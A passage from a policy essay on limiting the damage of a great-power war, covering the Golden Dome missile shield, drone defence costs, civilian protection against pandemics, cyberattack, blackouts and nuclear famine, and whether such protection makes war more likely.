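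Progress on Golden Dome by late 2026 was mostly in software and ground-based systems. The first large tests checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The Space Force plans the first flight demonstrations of orbital interceptors for 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026). A new ground-based interceptor passed two tests in 2026, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026). President Trump wanted the whole system working by January 2029, which now looks very unlikely.

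Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). In November, a draft Senate bill sharply cut the president's $17 billion request (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). Yet Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) lists Golden Dome among the bill's priorities. Both can be true if the programme gets less than the president requested but more of that money comes from the ordinary defence budget, which is a safer source than a special spending bill that may never pass.

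### How Russia and China have responded

In May 2025, Presidents Xi and Putin issued a joint statement that called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. Russia has also been developing weapons to get around missile defences, and in October 2025 it announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Putin had presented both in 2018 as answers to American missile defence. Interceptors in orbit cannot stop a torpedo. In 2021 China tested a missile that flew around the world before releasing a glider, a route that could avoid radars facing north.

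Golden Dome gives both countries a reason to build more of these weapons, although they began developing them before the programme existed. Some of the new weapons could make a war more deadly without making either country safer.

China has more cause for alarm than Russia because its arsenal is smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American first strike left China with 15 missiles that could reach the United States. An orbital layer able to stop ten at once, together with the 44 interceptors the United States already has in Alaska and California, might stop nearly all of them. A shield that Russia could easily overwhelm might still threaten China's ability to retaliate.

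AI could make this worse by helping to find weapons that would now survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible AI "superweapons" includes a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, and the ability to locate every mobile missile launcher. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply here too, but an attacker with a shield would not need to destroy every weapon.

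AI might also make the shield obsolete. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that many American defence systems are decades from delivery, while AI is speeding up the science that an enemy could use against them. The orbital layer would be easier to keep up to date, because engineers could improve the interceptors each time they replaced them.

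### The case for a limited shield

Supporters argue that having no shield is dangerous too. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, thinks an enemy might expect to frighten a largely defenceless United States out of responding with a small, carefully aimed attack. If a shield could stop a few missiles, that enemy would have to launch a much larger attack, which it would be less likely to risk. Peters also argues that Russia and China together could gain a first-strike advantage over the United States. Submarines weaken this argument, because neither country is known to be able to track them at sea.

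The best reason to build a missile defence is to stop an accidental or unauthorised launch. A single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city, and the country hit might retaliate before its leaders knew what had happened. Stopping that one missile would save the city and give them time to find out. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide missile defences generally weakened stability, but that there might be a level of defence that could stop accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries without weakening it. The first phase of the system planned at the time seemed to exceed that level.

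The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes aims closer to this limited role. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill a country's leaders. Leaders who expect to survive such an attack have less need to launch their missiles at the first warning, so protecting them could calm a crisis. But the same interceptors would also protect American leaders from retaliation after an American first strike. Rivals also can't be sure that a small shield will stay small, particularly if American companies can launch satellites quickly and cheaply.

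### Defences that threaten a rival less

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites anti-missile systems as evidence that defensive technology can be very destabilising. Its conclusion that peace comes from statecraft and not from innovation is too sweeping, because some defences do not affect a rival's nuclear forces and others reduce the incentive to strike first.

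Cheap defences against drones are the clearest example. They cannot stop the warhead of an intercontinental missile, which arrives at about 7 km a second, so they do not protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Recent wars have tested both drone defences and the more expensive systems that stop ballistic missiles. The figures below come from the defending governments or their allies, so the true interception rates may be somewhat lower.

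| Attack | Launched | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, 7 September 2025 | 810 drones and decoys | 747 (92%) |
| The same night | 13 missiles | 4 (31%) |
| Iran on a US base in Qatar, 23 June 2025 | 14 ballistic missiles | 13 (93%) |
| Iran on the UAE, first two days of the 2026 war | 541 drones | 506 (94%) |
| The same two days | 165 ballistic missiles | 152 (92%); the rest fell in the sea |

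More than 50 drones still hit something in Ukraine that night, and some of the drones that got past the Gulf's defences in March 2026 struck Amazon's data centres.

How long a defender can keep going depends on the cost of each interception. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone Russia uses in large numbers, costs about $35,000. Shooting down 747 drones with one Patriot each would cost about $3 billion. Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones instead, which cost about $2,500. If two thirds of them succeed, roughly the rate Ukrainian officials have reported, each interception takes 1.5 drones on average and costs $3,750. Stopping the same 747 drones would then cost about $2.8 million, not counting crews and radars, and the attacker would spend about nine times as much on each Shahed as the defender spent stopping it.

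This advantage may not last. Russia has introduced jet-powered versions of the Shahed that are too fast for many interceptor drones. Ballistic missiles are even harder to stop. Ukrainian air force data suggest that Ukraine stopped 37% of them in August 2025 but only 6% in September, apparently because Russia had altered its missiles to swerve near the end of their flight. Interceptors can also run out. In June 2025 the United States fired at least 100 THAAD interceptors, which cost about $13 million each, to help defend Israel, using about a quarter of its stock by some estimates.

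Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea of scaling probably applies to drone defence. A few interceptor crews leave gaps that drones can fly through, while enough crews can cover every likely route. In Taiwan, thousands of cheap interceptors around cities, ports and power stations would make an invasion harder and save civilians. They would give China no reason to fear for its nuclear forces, though China might still object to anything that made Taiwan harder to coerce.

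Air defence can also support an attack if it moves with an army. When Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in October 1973, their anti-aircraft missiles kept much of the Israeli air force away. A week later, the troops advanced beyond the missiles' range and suffered heavy losses. Fixed defences around civilian sites are therefore more reassuring than mobile ones near a border.

States can also protect their ability to retaliate by sending submarines to sea, moving missile launchers around or dispersing bombers. These moves can look threatening during a crisis, but Kent argues in his RAND memoir that they make a first strike less attractive to both sides. In the earlier example, suppose B hid enough warheads for 500 to survive A's attack instead of 300. A's shield would stop 200 and 300 would land. The index would rise from 0.40 to 0.86, higher than before A built the shield.

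A government can therefore have reason to welcome an enemy's precautions, though many officials find that hard to accept. In about 1985 an American working group criticised one of Kent's arms control proposals because it would encourage the Soviet Union to make its nuclear forces less vulnerable. The group removed the criticism only after he protested.

### Judging a proposed defence

A government considering a new defence can ask whom it protects, what it stops, how much an attacker would have to spend to overcome it, and whether it makes striking first more attractive.

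| Defence | Whom it protects | What it stops | Cost of overcoming it | Does it reward striking first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large national missile shield | The whole country, partly | Small attacks, or what is left after a first strike | Low compared with the shield | Yes, especially against a small arsenal |
| Small shield with an agreed limit | The whole country | Accidental launches and a few missiles | Low for a great power | Probably little |
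| Cheap interceptors at fixed sites | Cities, ports and power stations | Drones | High, until the drones improve | Very little |
| Air defence that moves with an army | Troops | Aircraft, drones and some missiles | Moderate | Sometimes, in a conventional war |
| Hidden or mobile nuclear forces | The ability to retaliate | Nothing directly | Very high | No, it discourages a first strike |

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed a similar standard for missile defence in 1985. A shield had to survive an attack on itself, and enlarging it had to cost less than building the extra missiles needed to beat it. On the CBO's figures, Golden Dome's orbital layer fails the cost test by a wide margin. Its satellites would also follow predictable orbits, so an enemy could destroy some of them just before launching its missiles.

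A small missile shield might still be worth having to stop accidental launches, if Washington could convince its rivals that it would stay small. The 1972 treaty with Moscow gave that assurance by limiting each side to 200 interceptors, which the two governments later cut to 100. A new agreement could cap interceptors on the ground and in orbit. Radars and telescopes can count satellites, but telling an armed one from an ordinary one might require inspections before launch.

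## Protecting civilians from pathogens, cyberattack, blackouts and famine

Air and missile defences reduce damage at the places an enemy attacks, but a great-power war could also kill people far from any target, through disease, failed computer systems, power cuts and hunger. The technology that protects against these dangers is mostly civilian, and much of it is useful in peacetime.

### The case for favouring defensive technology

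Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a general case for defensive technology in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up inventions that make people harder to harm, especially those that don't rely on a central authority. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than anti-missile systems, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains.

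An older academic version of this idea appears in *Differential technology development* (2022), in which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed that governments and funders try to delay technologies that increase risks and advance those that reduce them. They renamed the principle in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Sandberg, who also worked on the 2022 paper, explains in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development* why bans alone may not be enough. Past attempts to suppress technologies tended to fail when people could do the work cheaply and out of sight, as they can with software and much of biology.

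The main objection is that defensive knowledge can also help attackers. A vaccine can protect the army that releases the disease, and a program that finds software flaws works just as well for a thief. Funders may also misjudge whom their research will help. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in his work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber.

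This is a serious objection to some vaccine research and to tools that find software flaws, but it hardly applies to air filters, spare transformers or stored grain. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a technology acts directly on the danger, people can agree on how to measure its effect, and it improves something that already exists. He adds that it is often a good sign when a technology is unglamorous.

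In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism he had received was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon to build all these defences. He accepted that the world might need to slow AI down as well, for example with hardware controls that could cut available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. The risk of running out of time is also a reason to start with defences that are ready now.

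### Pathogens

The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation. Until a vaccine arrives, masks and clean air can reduce the spread of almost any airborne germ, including a new one.

A reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters costs about $30 and can last for years. American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants at least tenfold. Buying them for 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion, plus filters and storage. Respirators are the most readily available defence against a deadly pandemic, and they would let these workers keep power stations and food deliveries running while other people stayed at home.

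Cleaner indoor air protects people who aren't wearing anything. A standard model, the Wells–Riley equation, gives the chance of infection in a shared room as

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*k*/*Q*</sup>

where *Q* is the flow of clean air and *k* depends on how infectious the sick people are and how long the others stay. If a pupil has a 20% chance of catching a disease in a classroom with two air changes an hour, six air changes would reduce it to about 7%. Real schools give some support to the model. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the Covid pandemic and found roughly 80% fewer infections in the best-ventilated ones, though those schools may have differed in other ways. Portable filters cost a few hundred dollars each and need no building work.

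Far-ultraviolet light could clean the air faster. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, it damages germs but barely penetrates human skin or eyes. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that lamps emitting this light cut the number in the air by 98%. But a test chamber is very different from a crowded office, and the lamps produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove. The technology is promising, but it needs large trials in ordinary buildings before governments rely on it.

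Early detection gives the other defences more time to work. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means only a sixteenth as many people have caught the disease. Health agencies can look for germs in sewage or test travellers. An American programme that tests arriving air passengers reported the BA.3 variant of Covid 43 days before anyone else in North America. But most existing programmes test for known diseases. Finding an engineered germ may require sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which is more expensive.

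Together, these measures can stop an outbreak even if each is imperfect. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, clean air that prevented half of those infections and masks that prevented half of the rest would cut the number to 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink. *d/acc* describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042 that ends this way, with filtered air preventing much of the spread before most people have changed their behaviour.

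### Cyberattack

AI can already find and repair software flaws cheaply. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have become much better since then. Attackers can use them too, but defenders can search their own code before they release it.

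A larger test came in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed them in 2024, but the flaws stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026 the security team Calif used AI to develop working attacks, known as PHP2Shell. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collects warnings that an attacker could run malicious code on a server without logging in.

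Calif notified the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the programming language. Over the following months, the largest web hosts received fixes confidentially. The fixes became public on 21 October, and some site owners took their sites offline until they could install them.

Attacks began before the patches were released. Amazon recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, so somebody had either obtained the details or found the flaws independently. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale activity began shortly after the patches came out. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) has a headline about an attack that "ravages servers". But Whittaker and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no initial wave of mass break-ins.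 These accounts are compatible if most of the attempts failed.

By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to know, because a precaution that worked looks much like one that wasn't needed. Whittaker credits the early repairs, but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. He warned at the end of October that millions of websites and servers were still vulnerable. In November, a related flaw reopened the same line of attack despite the earlier repair, according to Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

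Publishing a software patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. If half of the remaining vulnerable servers install the patch every ten days, attackers who need 30 days to develop an attack will find 12.5% of servers still exposed. If AI lets them develop it in one day, they will find 93% exposed. Privately patching 60% of servers before publication would reduce that to 37%. Automatic updates and early access to patches for large hosts therefore become more valuable as AI speeds up attacks.

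An enemy might save the most damaging software flaws it has found for the first day of a war, so most of the repair work has to happen beforehand. Many of the computers that run water plants and power stations are old and hard to shut down for updates. Their operators need to disconnect them from the internet and practise running the equipment by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand.

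### Blackouts

Physical damage to a grid can take much longer to repair, and a long power cut can be deadly. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, about 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

Large transformers are a particular weakness of the power grid because they are hard to replace. Each can weigh hundreds of tonnes and cost several million dollars. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and recent waits have been two to four years. In 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported on a federal analysis that found that losing nine critical substations on a hot day could black out most of the United States.

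Keeping spare transformers can cut the wait for a replacement from years to days. In a 2012 trial, American engineers moved three specially designed emergency transformers by road from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than six days. At $5 million each, 100 spares would cost $500 million. Utilities would have to choose designs that fit many substations and store the spares well away from the transformers they would replace. Transformer factories are busy, so a government that waits for a crisis to order spares will get them too late.

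Another protection is islanding, which means disconnecting part of the grid and running it on local power. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, a small local grid in Sendai kept supplying a hospital while the surrounding city had no power. An American government laboratory found in 2018 that such systems typically cost $2–4 million per megawatt, which is affordable for hospitals and water pumps but expensive for a whole city. Solar panels and batteries can provide local power, although most home panels shut down in a power cut unless the owner has equipment that isolates the house from the grid. A data centre with its own power plant could also supply a nearby hospital if engineers had built the connection beforehand.

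### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could cause hunger in countries that no missile hit. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it would block sunlight for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled how six amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes, from a war between India and Pakistan using 100 small weapons, the world's crops would provide about 7% fewer calories over the following five years. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, the fall would reach about 90%. More than 5 billion people could then starve, compared with 360 million killed directly.

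These estimates describe a bad case in which international trade stops and farmers don't adapt, for example by planting hardier crops. The largest dispute is over how much soot would rise. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a fire after a nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate hardly changed. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated district was a suburb with too little to burn. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the effect depended on how much there was to burn. Smoke from lightly built areas would clear within weeks, while smoke from dense cities could dim sunlight for about four years.

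Evidence from real fires is mixed. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 mostly stayed low, but sunlight heated the smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 and lifted it to about 23 km. Severe cooling is therefore uncertain but quite possible. The soot would come mainly from cities, so keeping targets away from them would also reduce this danger.

World grain stocks equal about 30% of annual use. If countries shared, the stocks could cover a 7% fall in harvests for about four years, or a 90% fall for about four months. Sharing is doubtful, because China holds around half of the stocks and governments often ban exports when food is short. Other countries could build up their own stocks at moderate cost. Six months of basic calories for one person takes about 110 kg of grain, which costs roughly $27 at $250 a tonne, plus storage.

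More than a third of the world's grain feeds animals, so slaughtering livestock early and eating the grain would be the fastest response to a bad harvest. For larger or longer losses, researchers are studying resilient foods, which need little sunlight or grow well in the cold. Jehn and colleagues (2024) estimated that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months of a major nuclear war. Because of seaweed's iodine content, people could eat only part of it, and the rest would go to animal feed and fuel. Nobody has expanded seaweed farming nearly that fast. Trial farms and written plans would cost little and would show whether such rapid expansion is possible.

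### Shelters and public preparation

Finland's civil defence is unusually thorough. The country has about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, and the law requires one in most new buildings above 1,200 square metres. The shelters protect against collapsing buildings, toxic gas and fallout. People use many of them as storerooms, car parks and sports halls in peacetime, but must be able to clear them within 72 hours. The government also advises households to keep three days of food, water and medicine.

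Staying indoors for a few days can greatly reduce people's exposure to radiation, because fallout decays quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation level drops tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. After two days it is about 1% of its level one hour after the explosion, and after two weeks about 0.1%. However, no ordinary shelter would survive a nearby nuclear explosion, and people need enough warning to reach shelter.

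Finland has spread the cost of its shelters over some 70 years. A country starting now could not catch up quickly, and adding shelters to old buildings is expensive. But it could get some of the benefit within months by identifying suitable basements and underground car parks, putting up signs and telling people when to stay inside.

### Who pays

Markets supply too little of this protection because the people who pay for it receive only part of the benefit. An employer might spend $100 per worker on cleaner air and save $60 through fewer sick days, while the workers' families and neighbours gain another $80. The investment is worth making for society, but the employer loses $40 on it.

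Free software has the same problem. Companies and governments all over the world rely on the programming language PHP, but the foundation behind it has one full-time staff member, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). In May 2026, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team, and a German public agency had earlier funded an audit of the code. Whittaker notes that bug reports have since increased while the number of contributors has stayed about the same. A small annual payment from each large company that uses PHP would be more dependable than occasional grants.

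Governments are the obvious source of money, but voters give them little reason to spend it on preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Finland avoids this problem partly by funding its emergency stocks through a small energy levy, which doesn't depend on each year's budget.

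*d/acc* suggests making owners legally liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage hospitals and power companies to secure their systems, but it would not improve air quality or protect the food supply. Buterin also wants better ways to fund public goods. He admits that earlier experiments, including some he helped design, tended to reward popular projects over obscure but essential ones.

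Early public spending can also make later protection cheaper. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total shipped has doubled. If far-ultraviolet lamps followed the same pattern, seven doublings would cut the price of a $1,000 lamp to about $210. He adds that a useful defence needs only one willing funder, so a foundation or a small country can start the work while larger governments hesitate.

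### Which measures help most widely

A government with limited money could favour measures that would help in many kinds of war and that also have everyday uses.

| Measure | Wars in which it would help | Use without a war | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Biological, with some use against smoke and fallout dust | Pandemics, forest fires | Ready |
| Cleaner indoor air | Biological | Colds, flu, pollution | Filters are ready, far-ultraviolet lamps need trials |
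| Early detection | Biological | Any outbreak | Partly ready |
| Software repair | Nearly all | Constant, against crime | Ready, but installation is slow |
| Spare transformers and local grids | Conventional, cyber and nuclear | Storms and breakdowns | Ready, with long waits for equipment |
| Food stocks | Nuclear, and any that stops trade | Bad harvests | Ready |
| Resilient foods | Nuclear, if much soot rises | A huge volcanic eruption | Early research |
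| Shelters | Conventional and nuclear | Little, apart from the space | Ready, but slow to build |

Software repair and a sturdier power grid do best on this test. They would help in almost any great-power war and would recover much of their cost by reducing crime and shortening power cuts. Cleaner air would help in fewer kinds of war, but it would be justified even without the threat of war because it would prevent illness every winter.

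Resilient foods do badly on both counts, but they could matter to billions of people in the worst case. If a $100 million research programme had a one in 10,000 chance of being useful, and would then save 100 million lives, it would cost about $10,000 per expected life saved. The odds and the number of lives are guesses, but the programme could still be good value even if the true figures were much lower.

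## Whether a less destructive war becomes a more likely one

Protecting people from a great-power war could make leaders more willing to start one. On this view, the great powers have not fought each other since 1945 because their leaders fear ruin, so anything that limits the ruin also weakens the peace. Edward Luttwak, an American defence analyst, credited the long peace to "the very terror of nuclear weapons". The political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz thought that war between America and Russia had become almost impossible, partly because each side feared escalation to a general nuclear war. John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes both views but argues that nuclear weapons had little to do with the peace.

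The long peace since 1945 does not prove that fear of a destructive war prevents one. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* counts about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without one is about 20%. The peace is therefore some evidence that war has become rarer, but it could also be luck. If war has become rarer, trade and democracy may have contributed as much as fear.

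### How lower costs affect bargaining

In the earlier example of two states dividing a stake, both preferred a settlement to war whenever A's share was between 0.45 and 0.80. Halving the damage war would do to each side narrows this range to between 0.525 and 0.70. If the two states agree about their relative strength and can keep their promises, they can still settle within the narrower range, so the reduced damage does not make war more likely.

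The narrower range matters when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. With the original damage, A holds out for at least 0.55 (0.70 − 0.15) and B will concede up to 0.70 (0.50 + 0.20), so they can settle. With half the damage, A holds out for at least 0.625 and B will concede only up to 0.60, so no settlement is acceptable to both. They can settle only if the gap between their estimates is smaller than the combined damage, so halving the damage also halves how far apart their estimates can be before a settlement becomes impossible.

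A commitment problem has a similar effect. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of victory will rise from 60% this year to 80% next year. With the original damage, B can count on up to 0.35 if it waits a year, compared with 0.20 if it attacks now, so it waits. With half the damage, B can count on only up to 0.275 if it waits but would get 0.30 if it attacks now, so it attacks.

In the original example, A's chance of winning was about to rise to 100%, and B attacked even when the war would be more destructive. Making that war less destructive would have saved lives without making it more likely. Reducing the destruction makes war more likely only when the disagreement or the shift in power is small enough for a more destructive war to deter both sides but too large for a less destructive one to do so. Nobody knows how many real crises are like this.

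### How much extra risk is worth accepting

Suppose a measure cuts the harm a war would do by a fraction *r* but raises the probability of war from *P* to *P*′. Expected harm, the product of the two, still falls as long as

*P*′ / *P* < 1 / (1 − *r*)

A measure that cuts the harm of a war by 40% is therefore worth having unless it multiplies the chance of war by more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the chance was 3% without the measure, the measure would have to raise it above 5% to do more harm than good.

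| Cut in harm | Largest acceptable increase in the chance of war | A 3% chance could rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 3.3% |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 4% |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 5% |
| 50% | 2 times | 6% |
| 90% | 10 times | 30% |

The more a protection reduces the harm of a war, the more it can embolden leaders and still be worth having. It can embolden them further if some wars begin by accident, because protection should not make accidents more likely. If half of the 3% risk comes from accidents, the chance of a deliberate war would have to rise from 1.5% to more than 3.5% before a 40% cut in harm stopped being worthwhile.

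The margin is much narrower if the measure saves no lives in the worst wars. Suppose, with invented figures, that one great-power war in ten becomes all-out and kills a billion people, while the other nine kill 5 million each. A measure that prevents 40% of the deaths in the smaller wars, but none in the all-out ones, cuts average deaths per war by less than 2%. If the extra wars it caused were as likely as any other to become all-out, the measure would do more harm than good once it raised the chance of war from 3% to about 3.05%. If all the extra wars stayed small, the chance could rise to 4.8% before that happened.

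### Nuclear weapons and smaller wars

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in the 1960s that safety from nuclear war could encourage smaller wars. If two states both have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so each may feel freer to fight with conventional weapons. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. It implies that hiding nuclear forces, which makes a first strike less attractive, could make conventional war more likely.

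Robert Jervis doubted that the effect would be strong, because an attacker could never be sure that the fighting would stay under control. Powell's 2015 model of nuclear crises gives another reason for doubt. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, explain that in this model the danger of escalation can protect a weaker attacker. For example, India has the stronger army but hesitates to use its full strength against Pakistan for fear of nuclear war, which leaves Pakistan freer to make small attacks. Reducing the danger of escalation might then discourage such attacks, since India could respond with more force.

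Statistical studies disagree about whether the paradox exists. Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons, but that such pairs take more risks in less intense disputes. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) challenged both findings. Rauchhaus's results had implied that nuclear-armed pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, a figure that Bell and Miller (2013) traced to a computational error in a blog post on their work. Using what they consider the right method, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without the weapons. These pairs also did not seem more likely to have minor clashes, once the analysis allowed for how often they had clashed before getting the weapons.

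Bailo and Goldsmith criticise both studies for comparing nuclear rivals with thousands of pairs that had no reason to fight, such as Tanzania and Turkey. In their own data, only 44 pairs consisted of two nuclear-armed states, and 25 of those had no military conflict. They therefore looked closely at three pairs, and estimated how much each would have fought without nuclear weapons by combining the records of similar non-nuclear rivals. For India and Pakistan, for example, they used mostly the record of Egypt and Israel, with a large part from Greece and Turkey.

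After 1990, India and Pakistan clashed more than their stand-in did, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not clash more than theirs, and neither did North Korea and the United States. But the data end in 2010, so they cover only four years of a nuclear-armed North Korea and leave out the deadly border fighting between China and India in 2020.

Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as conflicts. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, included indirect conflicts and found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to have them. If they are right, fear of a ruinous war may move great-power fighting to other countries without ending it, and the people there suffer.

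None of these studies measures what happens when a government stores grain or moves data centres out of cities. These steps change the harm a war would do far less than nuclear weapons did, so they probably affect the chance of war much less too. But there are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states to study that researchers could miss even a large effect of nuclear weapons.

### The Cold War dispute over civil defence

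American officials had a similar argument about fallout shelters. President Kennedy called for a national shelter programme in 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to believe that a large programme would be futile and would make the United States look like "a nation difficult to deter from striking first". The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky recounted this at a congressional hearing in April 1976, published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976).

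The strategist Herman Kahn told the same hearing that he would protect people who were not targets even if this weakened deterrence. He pointed out that the strongest possible deterrent would be a Doomsday Machine, a device that would destroy everyone if war began, and that nobody wanted one. This is a good answer to the claim that more destruction always makes the world safer, but it doesn't settle how much deterrence to give up to save a given number of lives.

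The Soviet Union put far more effort into civil defence. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) estimated that an American retaliatory attack would cause well over 100 million Soviet casualties if the country had only a few hours to prepare. With a week or more to evacuate the cities and protect the evacuees, casualties could fall to the low tens of millions. If they fell to 30 million, the reduction would be at least 70%, which would be worthwhile unless it more than tripled the chance of war.

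The CIA did not think these defences would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because the leaders could not be confident the plans would work. Bad weather, a shortage of transport or a larger attack could ruin an evacuation. Emptying the cities could also lead the United States to put its forces on higher alert, so evacuation is more dangerous in a crisis than shelters built years earlier.

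Some supporters thought civil defence would make war less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, from the Reagan years, argued that similar protection on both sides would be stabilising, whereas a Soviet lead might persuade Moscow that it could strike and survive. Equal protection would remove that imbalance, but both sides would still lose less in a war.

Plans for limited nuclear war divided people in the same way. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, called for nuclear options short of an all-out attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces* concludes that this strengthened deterrence by making American threats easier to believe. *Nuclear weapons in the 1980s*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, warned instead that such plans may have given nuclear war "the illusion of acceptability".

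The illusion of protection could do more damage than real protection would. Panofsky told the 1976 hearing that Schlesinger's estimate of 800,000 American deaths assumed an attack that destroyed fewer than half of the Minuteman missiles. An attack that destroyed about 80% of them would kill 18 million people. A leader who believed the lower figure might accept more risk of war even though nobody was safer.

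Keay and Peters (2025) say in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* that no evidence supports the assumption that nuclear war always gets out of control. But no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there is also no evidence that leaders can reliably control such a war.

### Whose losses leaders count

A protective measure can embolden leaders only if they care about the losses it prevents. 80,000 Hours lists "unchecked interests" among the causes of war: leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Soviet civil defence gave priority to the leadership, then essential workers, then everyone else. The CIA estimated that virtually all of about 110,000 officials had space in hardened shelters, compared with perhaps 10–20% of people in cities.

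Protecting leaders is therefore more likely to affect their decisions than protecting the public is, although protecting leaders can also calm a crisis. Preventing famine in countries outside the war should hardly affect leaders' decisions, and it could save more lives than any other measure if a nuclear war blocked sunlight for years.

| Measure | Effect on the costs that leaders weigh | Probable effect on the chance of war |
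|---|---|---|
| Large national missile shield | Lowers them a great deal, if leaders trust it | Raises it, partly by rewarding a first strike |
| Data centres far from cities | Lowers them somewhat | Unclear, because remote sites are tempting targets but strikes on them may escalate less |
| Shelters for the public | Lowers them most where leaders answer to voters | Small, unless people overrate the shelters |
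| Food for countries outside the war | Almost none | Almost none |
| Prepared ways to stop | Lowers them, if leaders expect the plans to work | Small, and some of the same plans could prevent a war |
| Copies of civilian services | Lowers the defender's | May lower it, because attacks achieve less |
| Drone defences at fixed sites | Lowers the defender's and raises the attacker's | Probably lowers it |

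Preparations that work only after fighting starts can still affect the decision to fight, because leaders can foresee their effects. A missile shield would tempt a leader to fight more than a hotline would, because a hotline can help end a war only if the enemy answers it and agrees to terms, while a shield needs no help from the enemy.

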